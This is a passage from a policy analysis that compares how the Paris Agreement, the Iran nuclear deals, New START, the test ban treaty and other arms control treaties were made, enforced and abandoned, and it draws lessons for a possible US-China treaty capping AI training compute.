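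A more serious constitutional objection is that presidents use executive agreements and non-binding promises to avoid the checks on treaty-making. A legal scholar whose post the Tenth Amendment Center republished called Paris "of dubious constitutionality" for this reason, but accepted that presidents may use both forms and that it is hard to say when they go too far. In an article abstracted in ILReports' *Bodansky & Spiro* (2016), Bodansky and Peter Spiro dispute the usual assumption that an agreement without a congressional vote must rest on the president's powers alone. They argue that Congress had in effect approved Paris through its earlier actions. Their argument seems persuasive for reporting duties that the Senate accepted in 1992, but would be much less so for a new numerical limit.

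Whether or not the law required a Senate vote, skipping it had a political drawback. Senators who opposed the agreement had no part in it and told other governments not to count on it. "The next president could simply tear it up," the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, said that December, according to the AIP, a physics organisation that reports on science policy.

### Eleven months from text to treaty

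The agreement opened for signature on 22 April 2016, and the United States signed that day. On 3 September, in Hangzhou, Obama and President Xi Jinping handed the UN Secretary-General their countries' instruments for joining the agreement. To enter into force, it needed 55 parties together producing 55 percent of global emissions. The White House's *President Obama* (2016), a record of his remarks at the ceremony, puts the American and Chinese share at about 40 percent. Enough other parties had joined by early October, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election.

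The Paris Agreement entered into force less than eleven months after adoption and six and a half months after the first signatures. Of the multilateral arms control treaties compared earlier, only the Limited Test Ban was faster. Joining by executive agreement saved Obama time and avoided a Senate vote that the agreement would very probably have lost. The entry-into-force clause also helped because it named no countries, so no single government could block the agreement, as any of 44 can under the CTBT. The United States and China together could almost have blocked it, because without them nearly all the other large emitters would have had to join.

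Obama and Xi also prepared the way for the Paris Agreement by announcing their national targets together in Beijing in November 2014, more than a year before it was adopted. The United States and China could likewise announce limits on AI training before other countries join them in a treaty.

The Paris Agreement entered into force quickly, but it imposed no binding limit on emissions, so it is not a fair comparison for the arms control treaties.

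### Leaving, returning and leaving again

A party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and must then wait another year. The table shows how these rules worked in practice. The dates for the two most recent withdrawals come from the United Nations' official notices, *United States of America* (2025) and *United States of America* (2026).

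| Step | Announced or ordered | Formal notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit from Paris | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Return to Paris | 20 January 2021 | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Second exit from Paris | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Exit from the 1992 convention | 7 January 2026 | 27 February 2026 | Due 27 February 2027 |

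The first exit took 41 months, even though the Trump administration gave notice on the first day it could, as the United Nations (2019) confirmed. The withdrawal took effect the day after the 2020 election. President Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days. By January 2025 the three-year bar on giving notice had expired, so Trump's second exit took little more than a year.

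The Paris Agreement's three-year restriction on giving notice of withdrawal was also weaker than it looked. Any country that leaves the 1992 climate convention automatically leaves Paris, and the convention's own three-year restriction had expired in the 1990s. Trump could have given notice under the convention in June 2017 and been out of both by June 2018, but he chose not to. Negotiators who attach an AI agreement to an older treaty should check that the older treaty's exit clause does not let countries leave the new agreement sooner than its own clause allows.

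The waiting periods also failed to preserve American policy. In his first term, Trump moved to repeal the Clean Power Plan while the United States was still a party to Paris. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026), the United States sent no delegation to the annual climate summit in 2025, during the second notice period, and breached the 1992 convention by failing to report its emissions. Governments could not rely on a notice period in an AI agreement to keep the limit working either. Because AI is advancing quickly, a waiting period as long as the first would be a serious risk for a government that obeyed it.

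No other country followed the United States out. In 2020 it became the first of the agreement's 188 parties to withdraw, according to the American Society of International Law. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) reports that even Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, is an ally of Trump's, was still a member when the second US withdrawal took effect. The only other countries outside the agreement were Iran, Libya and Yemen, which had never joined.

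The survival of the Paris Agreement is good evidence that a large agreement can outlive the departure of a leading member. It is weaker evidence about agreements that impose costly limits, because a government can stay in the Paris Agreement while missing its target. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, where the targets were binding. The American departure from Paris also did harm even though others stayed. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) describes a UN report that projects warming of 2.6 degrees Celsius this century if other countries keep their pledges, 0.3 degrees more than a comparable estimate a year earlier. According to the report, the abandoned American pledge made greater warming more likely. If either country left a two-country compute cap, there would be no other members to carry it on.

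### Leaving a treaty the Senate approved

In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 climate convention and 65 other international bodies. No other country has announced that it would leave the convention. As of November 2026, the United States was due to remain a party until 27 February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

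The Senate did not vote on the withdrawal, and courts have never settled whether it must. Sue Biniaz, a former State Department lawyer who helped design the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief that under the mainstream legal view, a president can withdraw alone. The convention had about as much Senate support as any treaty can get, so Senate approval does not stop a president from leaving.

Senate approval might still slow a withdrawal. The United States stayed in the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved, for more than three decades, including all of Trump's first term, when he withdrew from the Paris Agreement. But the convention also asked much less of the United States than a binding emissions target would have, so it is hard to attribute the country's long membership to the Senate vote.

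Senate approval may even make an exit harder to reverse. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, so a later president could rejoin without a new vote. Oona Hathaway of Yale agrees, and notes that President Carter had the United States rejoin the International Labour Organization in 1980 without asking Congress. But no court has tested the theory for a treaty like this one, and Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, thinks a new Senate vote would be necessary and sees "no way back now". If she is right, a president can withdraw without the Senate but a successor would need a two-thirds vote there to rejoin, whereas Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in thirty days.

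A future president would also have to rejoin the convention before rejoining Paris, because only parties to the convention can join Paris. Compute thresholds revised by executive agreement under a parent treaty would carry the same risk, since a later president could end US participation in both by leaving the treaty.

### A compute agreement on the Paris model

The table applies Bodansky's conditions to Paris and to a binding compute cap.

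| Condition for joining without a vote | Paris Agreement | Binding compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Existing US law is enough to carry it out | Met, since the target did not bind | Doubtful |
| No binding cap | Met | Not met |
| No new binding financial commitments | Met | Could be met |
| Binding duties are procedural | Largely met | Not met |
| Builds on a treaty the Senate approved | Met | No obvious treaty exists |

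Bodansky offered these conditions as a guide to how firm the president's authority would be, so an executive agreement on compute that failed them would not automatically be unlawful. But Obama could avoid the Senate largely because of the same features that left emissions without a binding limit. The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, which had binding targets.

An AI agreement modeled on Paris would require each government to announce its own ceiling on training compute, report its largest training runs and accept questions from the other side. A president could probably agree to much of this alone, at least for information the government already held. The reports might be valuable, since each government would learn more about what the other was training. But if an American company exceeded the announced ceiling, China could object that the United States had changed its policy,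 not that it had violated the agreement.

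## The Iran deals of 2015 and 2026

In 2015, the Obama administration negotiated both the Paris Agreement and a nuclear deal with Iran, and avoided a Senate treaty vote on each. Unlike Paris, the Iran deal set exact limits with strict inspections, but the governments did not intend any of it to be legally binding. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. In June 2026, he signed a much shorter political commitment with Iran, which broke down within a month.

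### The interim deal of 2013

The dispute was over enriched uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons need about 90 percent, and the same centrifuges can produce both. Iran said its programme was peaceful, but the Security Council had imposed sanctions over it.

On 24 November 2013 Iran agreed a Joint Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It took effect 57 days later, on 20 January 2014, faster than any of the arms control treaties compared earlier. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, began diluting or converting its more highly enriched uranium, and stopped adding centrifuges. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear sites, got daily access to the enrichment plants. In return, Iran received some sanctions relief, including about $4.2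 billion of its own frozen oil money. The money came in instalments, so the other governments could stop releasing it if Iran stopped complying.

The plan was a political commitment meant to last six months. The parties kept extending it, and it held for two years until the full deal replaced it.

### Limits and inspections in the JCPOA

The same governments and the European Union finished the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA, on 14 July 2015. It was 159 pages long, including its annexes.

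| Subject | Main limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No higher than 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, at one site | 10 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Heavy-water reactor at Arak | Disable the core and rebuild to a design that makes little plutonium | No other heavy-water reactors for 15 years |

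The Obama administration estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one weapon, up from two or three months.

Inspectors could monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25. Until its parliament ratified the IAEA's Additional Protocol, Iran also agreed to apply it provisionally, which widened inspectors' access to undeclared sites. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a joint commission of the eight participants could order it to grant access if five members voted to do so. The United States, the three European governments and the EU could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China. The procedure could take up to 24 days.

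A 24-day delay was tolerable for uranium because traces of it are hard to remove from a building. It would be much riskier for a compute cap, because a developer could delete logs and move a model elsewhere within hours. Inspectors would therefore need records that the operator could not alter.

### A political commitment under congressional review

Nobody signed the JCPOA, and the State Department told Congress that it consisted of political commitments and was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. Secretary of State John Kerry explained to a House committee that it had become impossible to get a treaty through the Senate. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, did not want his parliament to vote on the deal either, because a vote could turn a voluntary undertaking into a legal obligation.

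Congress had already given itself a role through the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which the Senate passed 98 to 1 in May 2015. The act covers any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme that commits the United States to act, whether or not it is legally binding. The president must send Congress the text within five days, with an assessment of how well the United States can verify it and a certification that it serves American non-proliferation goals. Congress then has 30 days to review the agreement, or 60 in the case of the JCPOA because it arrived in the summer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), the president may not waive statutory sanctions during that period. If Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval, the agreement stands, but the president cannot give Iran the sanctions relief it provides for.

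The president can veto such a resolution. Under the Review Act, 34 senators, the same number that can defeat a treaty, are then enough to sustain the veto and save the deal. Obama did not need the veto, because on 10 September 2015 the deal's opponents fell two votes short of the 60 they needed to end debate on the disapproval resolution, with 58 senators in favor and 42 against.

Congress could pass a similar law for AI agreements, and it would cover political commitments as easily as treaties. But the Review Act works by blocking sanctions relief, and a pledge only to limit AI training might not require a waiver that Congress could block. The law would have more force if the president also offered China something that Congress controlled, such as looser limits on chip exports.

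### Resolution 2231 and snapback

The Security Council endorsed the JCPOA unanimously in Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015. The resolution would end the Council's earlier sanctions once inspectors confirmed Iran's first steps. It called on states to support the nuclear limits but did not clearly make them legal obligations.

It also created snapback, a procedure for restoring the old sanctions. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China thereby gave up the power to shield Iran with a veto until October 2025, when the procedure expired.

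The United States or China could break a compute cap and then veto any penalty. Snapback could remove that veto if the two governments agreed on the penalties in advance. However, each would have to accept automatic sanctions against itself, and other countries would have to enforce them against one of the world's two largest economies.

### From compliance to snapback

The JCPOA went into operation on 16 January 2016, six months after the governments agreed the text. The participants formally adopted it only on 18 October 2015, after the review in Congress, and Iran then took about three months to do the physical work. Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026), an opinion article that favours diplomacy with Iran, recounts that Iran shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. The United States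 and the EU waited until the IAEA had verified these steps before suspending their nuclear-related secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for doing business with Iran.

The IAEA found Iran within the main limits in its regular reports up to May 2018. Iran twice slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors use, and corrected this by sending some abroad. The Trump administration certified Iranian compliance to Congress twice in 2017. Trump refused to certify it again that October, arguing that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. He announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018.

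Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in steps, starting in 2019 with those on its uranium stock and enrichment level. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching to 60 percent, for which it had little civilian use. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg at that level, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month.

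Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism expired. Only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so nobody had to use a veto, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Although the procedure had worked as written, Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which left enforcement largely to governments that already had their own sanctions. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal.

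### Whether a treaty would have lasted longer

Critics of the JCPOA's legal form predicted fairly accurately how it would end. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke a deal that Congress had not approved. Three years later, Trump withdrew from the deal without a vote in Congress and without breaking a treaty.

The lack of a signature probably mattered less than how the United States lifted its sanctions. Congress never repealed them, and the president only waived them for limited periods. One important waiver, on Iran's oil revenue, lasts only 120 days at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service. A later president could therefore end American participation by letting the waivers lapse. If Congress had approved the deal and repealed the sanctions, Trump would have needed a new law or his own emergency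 powers to replace them. Those powers are broad, so repeal would have only partly protected the deal.

This reading is flawed because Obama could not have got a treaty through the Senate. Only 42 senators sided with him in the September vote, and a treaty would have needed 67. The 47 who signed the letter were 13 more than the number needed to defeat one. Senate approval would not have stopped Trump from leaving either. He ordered the United States out of the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. A treaty would probably have required some months of notice, but Trump gave companies 90 or 180 days before the sanctions returned anyway.

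The more convincing reading is therefore the second, that the realistic alternative to the political commitment was no deal, or a different deal that more senators could accept. The commitment's weak legal form still did damage later. Just Security criticises President Biden for not rejoining when he took office. When talks began, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, and Biden could not give one. He had rejoined the Paris Agreement in thirty days, but that required nothing from a rival that had already seen the United States withdraw.

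Iran had also taken steps that were slow to reverse, while Trump could reverse the American ones in an afternoon. In an AI deal, the American steps might be the harder ones to reverse. If the United States sold China advanced chips in return for a limit on training, it could stop further sales after a violation but could not recover the chips it had already delivered.

### The Islamabad Memorandum

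The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during another round of negotiations. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed a few days later. Shafaq News' *Iran's FM blames US for collapse of near Islamabad deal* (2026) reports that Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi claimed the two sides had been "inches away" from a memorandum. The United States began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April.

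The two governments announced a deal on 14 June. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports that on 17 June Trump signed it at Versailles and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it in Tehran. Pakistan signed as witness and mediator. The table lists the main terms from News Central Asia's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), grouped by when they were due.

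| Subject | From signature or soon after | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Permanent end on all fronts, including Lebanon | Confirmation in the final deal |
| Shipping | The US lifts its blockade within 30 days; Iran arranges safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz, free for 60 days | Who administers the strait |
| Nuclear programme | Iran keeps its programme as it is | Enrichment and the disposal of enriched uranium |
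| Sanctions | No new US sanctions; waivers for Iranian oil exports | A schedule for ending all sanctions |
| Money | Iran regains its frozen funds, by procedures still to be agreed | A reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion |

The United States and Iran committed to reach a final deal within 60 days, extendable by mutual consent, and to have the Security Council endorse it in a binding resolution. They thus planned to repeat the 2015 method of agreeing on a political text first and then taking it to the Council. The memorandum left the hardest questions open, as Reuters observed in *US releases full text of US-Iran MOU* (ARY News, 2026).

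Even the memorandum's legal status was unclear when the presidents signed it. Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, writes in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) that words such as "undertake" and "agree" suggested a binding agreement, while the absence of any clause on disputes, amendment or termination suggested the opposite. The State Department later classified it as a non-binding instrument, according to the Congressional Research Service. In Dunya News' *Iran says efforts underway for revival of Islamabad memorandum with US* (2026), however, a spokesman for Iran's interior ministry calls it an official decision, approved by the Supreme National Security Council and endorsed by the Supreme Leader. The Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, endorsed it reluctantly, saying he had permitted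 the signing despite holding a different view of what the text should contain.

### The Review Act in June 2026

The White House sent the text to Congress on 18 June, a day after Trump signed it, according to The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026). It apparently did not send the verification assessment or the certification that the Review Act requires, and it also seems to have withheld related documents. Vice President JD Vance had spoken of "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some of them oral, and US envoy Steve Witkoff reportedly mentioned a side letter inviting the IAEA to inspect Iran's nuclear sites. Meeks, Smith and Himes, three senior House Democrats, had written to the Secretary of State to ask when the administration would comply with the act.

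On 22 June the Treasury lifted sanctions on Iranian oil sales, four days into a period when the act forbids this. The administration seems to have relied on a Justice Department opinion that some or all of the act did not apply. Kittrie writes that it showed the opinion to neither Congress nor the public. One possible argument for that view is that the memorandum was only an agreement to negotiate a nuclear agreement. The Congressional Research Service had raised this possibility before the text was public, but the argument fits poorly with Iran's promise to hold its nuclear programme at its current level.

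Congress did not have time to settle the matter, because the 30-day review would have ended around 18 July, and by then the United States had already revoked the oil waiver and restored the blockade. If Trump had obeyed the act, Iran would have received no relief from statutory oil sanctions before the deal collapsed, and might have had less reason to sign. Just Security therefore recommends that Congress repeal the act, or at least allow relief during the review. But it is just as reasonable to worry that a president who can ignore a review law for a month can carry out a short deal from start to finish before Congress responds.

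### How the memorandum broke down

The United States lifted its blockade on 18 June. About ten days later it blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and launched strikes in response. Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July.

The decisive break came on 7 July, when the United States struck Iran again and revoked the oil waiver after attacks on three tankers, according to CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers*. American officials attributed the attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but Singh's *US revokes Iran oil sanctions waiver* reports that a British shipping monitor had cited only "unidentified projectiles" and that nobody had immediately claimed responsibility. An American official called the memorandum "entirely performance-based", meaning Iran would get benefits only for good behaviour. Iran's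 foreign ministry called the revocation a gross violation of paragraph 10, which promised the waivers until sanctions ended.

Trump notified Congress on 10 July that military operations had resumed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Central Command to resume Iran port blockade on Tuesday* (2026). The naval blockade resumed on 14 July (U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Forces to Resume Naval Blockade Against Iran*, 2026). The memorandum had been in effect for 26 days, during which more than 80 million barrels of Iranian oil and fuel, worth about $6 billion, left the region, according to gCaptain's *U.S. to Resume Maritime Blockade of Iran on Tuesday*. The Trump administration had by then declared the memorandum effectively over. Iran's deputy foreign minister said his government had suspended its own commitments (Daily Pakistan's *Iran officially suspends Islamabad MoU, escalating attacks in Gulf*).

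The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final deal, according to Legis1 (2026), a site that tracks Congress. But the memorandum had no termination clause, so each side could decide whether any of it still applied, which is why Iranian officials could still talk about reviving it in September. On 20 September the secretary of Iran's security council announced seven conditions the United States would have to meet before talks could resume. Iran has never published the full list, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *L'Iran dit n'avoir « plus rien à discuter » avec les États-Unis* (2026), but officials have mentioned an end to the war, the release of frozen funds and the lifting of the blockade.

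In November Araghchi described the memorandum as no longer in effect and blamed an American violation, though he thought its terms could still form the basis of a final agreement (Al-Ahed News' *Araghchi*). Two days earlier Trump had called it a "waste of time." "You go right to a contract, forget the memorandum," he said (World Israel News' *Trump* (2026)). On 20 November he told reporters that he wanted "a real deal, not a fake deal" (JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026)). At the start of December the blockade was still in place. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying messages between the two governments after months of deadlock.

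### Three political commitments compared

The interim plan of 2013 is a fairer comparison for the memorandum than the more obvious JCPOA, because the plan was also a short text meant to keep the situation stable while negotiators worked on a full deal.

| | Interim plan, 2013 | JCPOA, 2015 | Islamabad Memorandum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed text to operation | 57 days | 6 months | 4 days |
| Length | 4 pages, plus technical arrangements | 159 pages | 3 pages |
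| Verification | Daily inspector access to enrichment plants | Continuous monitoring; access to disputed sites within 24 days | Monitoring mechanism still to be set up |
| Survival | 2 years, until the JCPOA replaced it | 28 months until the US left | 26 days until the blockade resumed |

All three were political commitments involving the United States and Iran, so legal form alone cannot explain why one lasted two years and another less than a month. Circumstances explain part of the difference. Turani (2026), in *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US*, stresses that governments negotiated the JCPOA in peacetime, while the memorandum was a rapid attempt to stop a war. Iran had also been attacked twice within a year while negotiating, which left it little reason to trust American promises.

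The drafting of the 2026 deal made matters worse. In 2013 each side knew which steps it had to take, and inspectors could confirm Iran's. In 2026 Iran promised only its "best efforts" on safe passage and left future control of the strait to later talks. The two governments soon disagreed over that control. Under paragraph 13, nuclear talks would begin only once both sides had started to carry out the terms on fighting, shipping, oil and frozen money, and would continue only while both kept doing so. A dispute over tankers could therefore stop the nuclear talks, even if neither side had changed its nuclear position.

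Negotiators of a US-China deal on AI would also be tempted to bundle it with other issues, because a summit that produced a pause in training would probably also cover tariffs, chips and Taiwan. The 2013 plan suggests keeping the AI part separate, short and exact, with benefits delivered in instalments. Starting within 57 days, as the 2013 plan did, would still be harder, because the IAEA had been inspecting Iran's declared nuclear sites for decades before 2013, while no comparable body has inspectors in American or Chinese data centres.

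## New START and the test ban: how ratified treaties end

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had the Senate approval that critics of the 2015 Iran deal wanted for that agreement. Russia still suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia also revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban, and American presidents have left three other arms control treaties without asking the Senate.

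### What the Senate vote cost

President Obama and Russian President Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. Among senators, Obama most needed to win over Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who wanted more money for the nuclear arsenal and the laboratories that maintain it. The administration pledged $80 billion over ten years, then added $5 billion, according to MPR News' *Senate ratifies nuke pact, delivering win to Obama* (2010). The administration also sent officials to Arizona to reassure Kyl. On 16 November, he announced that he still didn't think the Senate could finish the treaty that year. A Senate staffer told the Arms Control Association that "the price for New START just went up".

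Obama pressed for a vote anyway, because Republicans would hold more seats in the next Congress. He wrote a letter supporting all four planned phases of American missile defence. The Senate amended its resolution approving the treaty, but not the treaty itself. Isaacs and Reif, two arms control advocates, describe one amendment that sped up spending on the nuclear weapons complex and another that rejected Russia's reading of the treaty's language on missile defence. The second also declared the preamble non-binding, which mattered again in 2023.

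The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 111th Congress > Senate > Vote 695*. With 97 senators voting, it needed 65 votes. Thirteen Republicans supported it. Kyl voted against it, although he had obtained an $85 billion commitment, The Washington Times (2010) reported.

In return for approving a compute cap, senators might ask for something similar, such as more money for military AI or for data centres that stay within the cap. Chinese leaders would then have to judge whether the spending was meant to win Senate votes for the treaty or to prepare the United States to leave it.

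### The extension of 2021

New START was due to last ten years, but its text let the two governments extend it once, by up to five years. The Senate had accepted this option along with the rest of the treaty, so President Biden could use it without a new vote. Russia's parliament did vote on the extension, and approved it in a day. The extension took effect on 3 February 2021, two weeks after Biden took office and two days before the treaty would have expired.

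The United States and Russia extended New START very quickly in 2021 through an executive agreement under the existing treaty. Republican members of Congress later complained that Biden had agreed "naively", but they had no vote on the extension. Two governments could also use this kind of agreement to revise an AI threshold set by a treaty.

### Russia's suspension

Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. By February 2023 the two governments had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law. But the last of those inspections took place before March 2020, when both sides paused them because of the pandemic.

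The United States asked to resume inspections in August 2022. Russia refused and exempted all its sites, using a clause that lets a party temporarily exempt a facility from inspection. It argued that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. In November, Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission shortly before it was due to start and would not set a new date. The State Department told Congress in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty on both counts, though it thought Russia had probably stayed under the warhead limit.

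Putin announced the suspension on 21 February. His conditions for resuming were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks (Bugos, 2023, *Russia Suspends New START*). Russia stopped sending data and most notifications, but promised to stay within the numerical limits until the treaty expired and to continue announcing missile launches.

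The table shows how close each side was to those limits, using the last figures each had declared.

| What the treaty counted | Limit | United States, March 2023 | Russia, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers | 1,550 | 1,419 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 662 | 540 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

Russia was one warhead below the ceiling, so even a small increase would have put it over. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but thought it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* had warned that confidence in the warhead count would fade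 without inspections.

Nearly five years after the last inspection, the United States could still rule out large-scale cheating because satellites can count silos and submarines. It would have no comparable way to check compliance with a compute cap without inspections.

### Was the suspension lawful?

New START let either party withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty did not mention suspension, and when Russia suspended it, the State Department called the move "legally invalid".

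New START has no suspension clause, but general treaty law still allows suspension in some cases. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may suspend a two-party treaty if the other has committed a material breach or, in rare cases, if circumstances have changed fundamentally. In February 2019, the United States cited a breach involving a Russian missile when it suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty, which also had no suspension clause.

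The Russian Foreign Ministry invoked both grounds. It accused the United States of exceeding the numerical limits and obstructing Russian inspections. The State Department denied these accusations point by point. The ministry also argued that American policy towards Russia contradicted the principles in the treaty's preamble and so amounted to a fundamental change. This second argument looks weak, because the change has to transform what the parties still have to do under the treaty, and the war in Ukraine had not altered what it takes to count warheads. The Senate had also put on record in 2010 that the preamble did not bind the United States. New START provided no court to decide these disputes, so each government acted on its own view.

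The United States answered with countermeasures. These are steps that would normally break an obligation, but that international law permits a state to take in order to bring another state back into compliance. They must be proportionate and reversible. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four:

- withholding the half-yearly data on American forces, from March 2023
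- withholding notifications about the status and location of missiles and launchers, from June
- revoking the visas of Russian inspectors
- withholding technical data from missile tests

The United States continued to observe the numerical limits and published its overall totals. Russia did not return to compliance. By June 2023 the treaty was in force but worked much like the SALT II limits after 1980, as two parallel promises to stay under the same numbers. Unlike with SALT II, however, Russia still had a legal duty, in the American view, to meet the treaty's other obligations.

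Suspension suited Russia better than withdrawal would have. It took effect within a week, without the three months' notice that withdrawal required, and Russia could have returned without ratifying anything again. Negotiators of a compute cap should expect the same move. They could, for example, allow suspension on short notice but require both sides to keep reporting their largest training runs while it lasted.

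### Taking back a ratification

The United States signed the CTBT on the day it opened in September 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, leaving it well short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect small secret tests or keep its own weapons reliable without testing. The vote did not cancel the American signature, and no later president has formally renounced the signature.

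Russia ratified the test ban treaty in 2000. On 2 November 2023, Putin signed a law revoking the ratification, after both houses of parliament had approved it. Russian officials said they aimed to mirror the American position.

The revocation changed little in law. The CTBT was not in force, so its ban did not bind Russia before or after the revocation. Russia was still a signatory, obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and it kept operating its part of the monitoring network. The main legal effect was to raise the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine.

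The practical effect of revocation is harder to judge. It did not by itself start a new round of tests, but it removed a reason for Russian restraint that did not depend on American behaviour. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later Putin asked his government for proposals on testing, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). He said that Russia had adhered to the CTBT and would respond if the United States or another party tested. In February 2026 the State Department accused Russia and China of secret tests and said Trump was prepared to resume American testing (The Washington Times, 2026).

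Russia's ratification of the nuclear test ban stood for 23 years without persuading the United States or China to ratify it. Neither country would want to ratify a compute cap first and then wait for the other. They could hand over their ratifications at the same time, as is usual for treaties between two countries and as Obama and Xi did with their instruments for joining the Paris Agreement.

### How presidents leave treaties alone

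The US Constitution sets out how the country makes treaties but not how it leaves them. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, as part of recognising the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that Carter needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or of majorities in both houses. An appeals court reversed that ruling, and in December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the lower courts to dismiss the case.

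The justices who voted to dismiss *Goldwater v. Carter* did not agree on a reason. Four thought it raised a political question for the other branches. Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a body had not opposed the president. Only William Brennan would have ruled that Carter had the power to end the Taiwan treaty, based on the president's authority to recognise foreign governments. The Court therefore never held that presidents may withdraw from treaties on their own. The Taiwan treaty ended anyway, and later presidents have treated the matter as settled.

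| Treaty | Entry into force | US notice | US exit | Main American reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | October 1972 | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | To build defences against missiles from smaller hostile states |
| INF Treaty | June 1988 | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | A Russian missile that the treaty banned |
| Open Skies Treaty | January 2002 | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Russian restrictions on flights |

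The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, but these wide margins did not prevent US withdrawal from either. When 32 House members sued over the ABM withdrawal, a federal judge dismissed their case as well.

Congress tried to slow the US exit from Open Skies, which let more than thirty countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. A December 2019 law required the administration to inform Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The administration did not wait, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. Russia then left the treaty in December 2021.

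In December 2023 Congress passed a stronger law, which forbids a president to take the United States out of NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. No president has tested it. Congress could attach the same condition to a treaty on AI. That would at least answer Powell's objection, because a president who left anyway would be defying Congress as a whole. But it would give China only limited assurance, because the cap might be obsolete before a court ruled.

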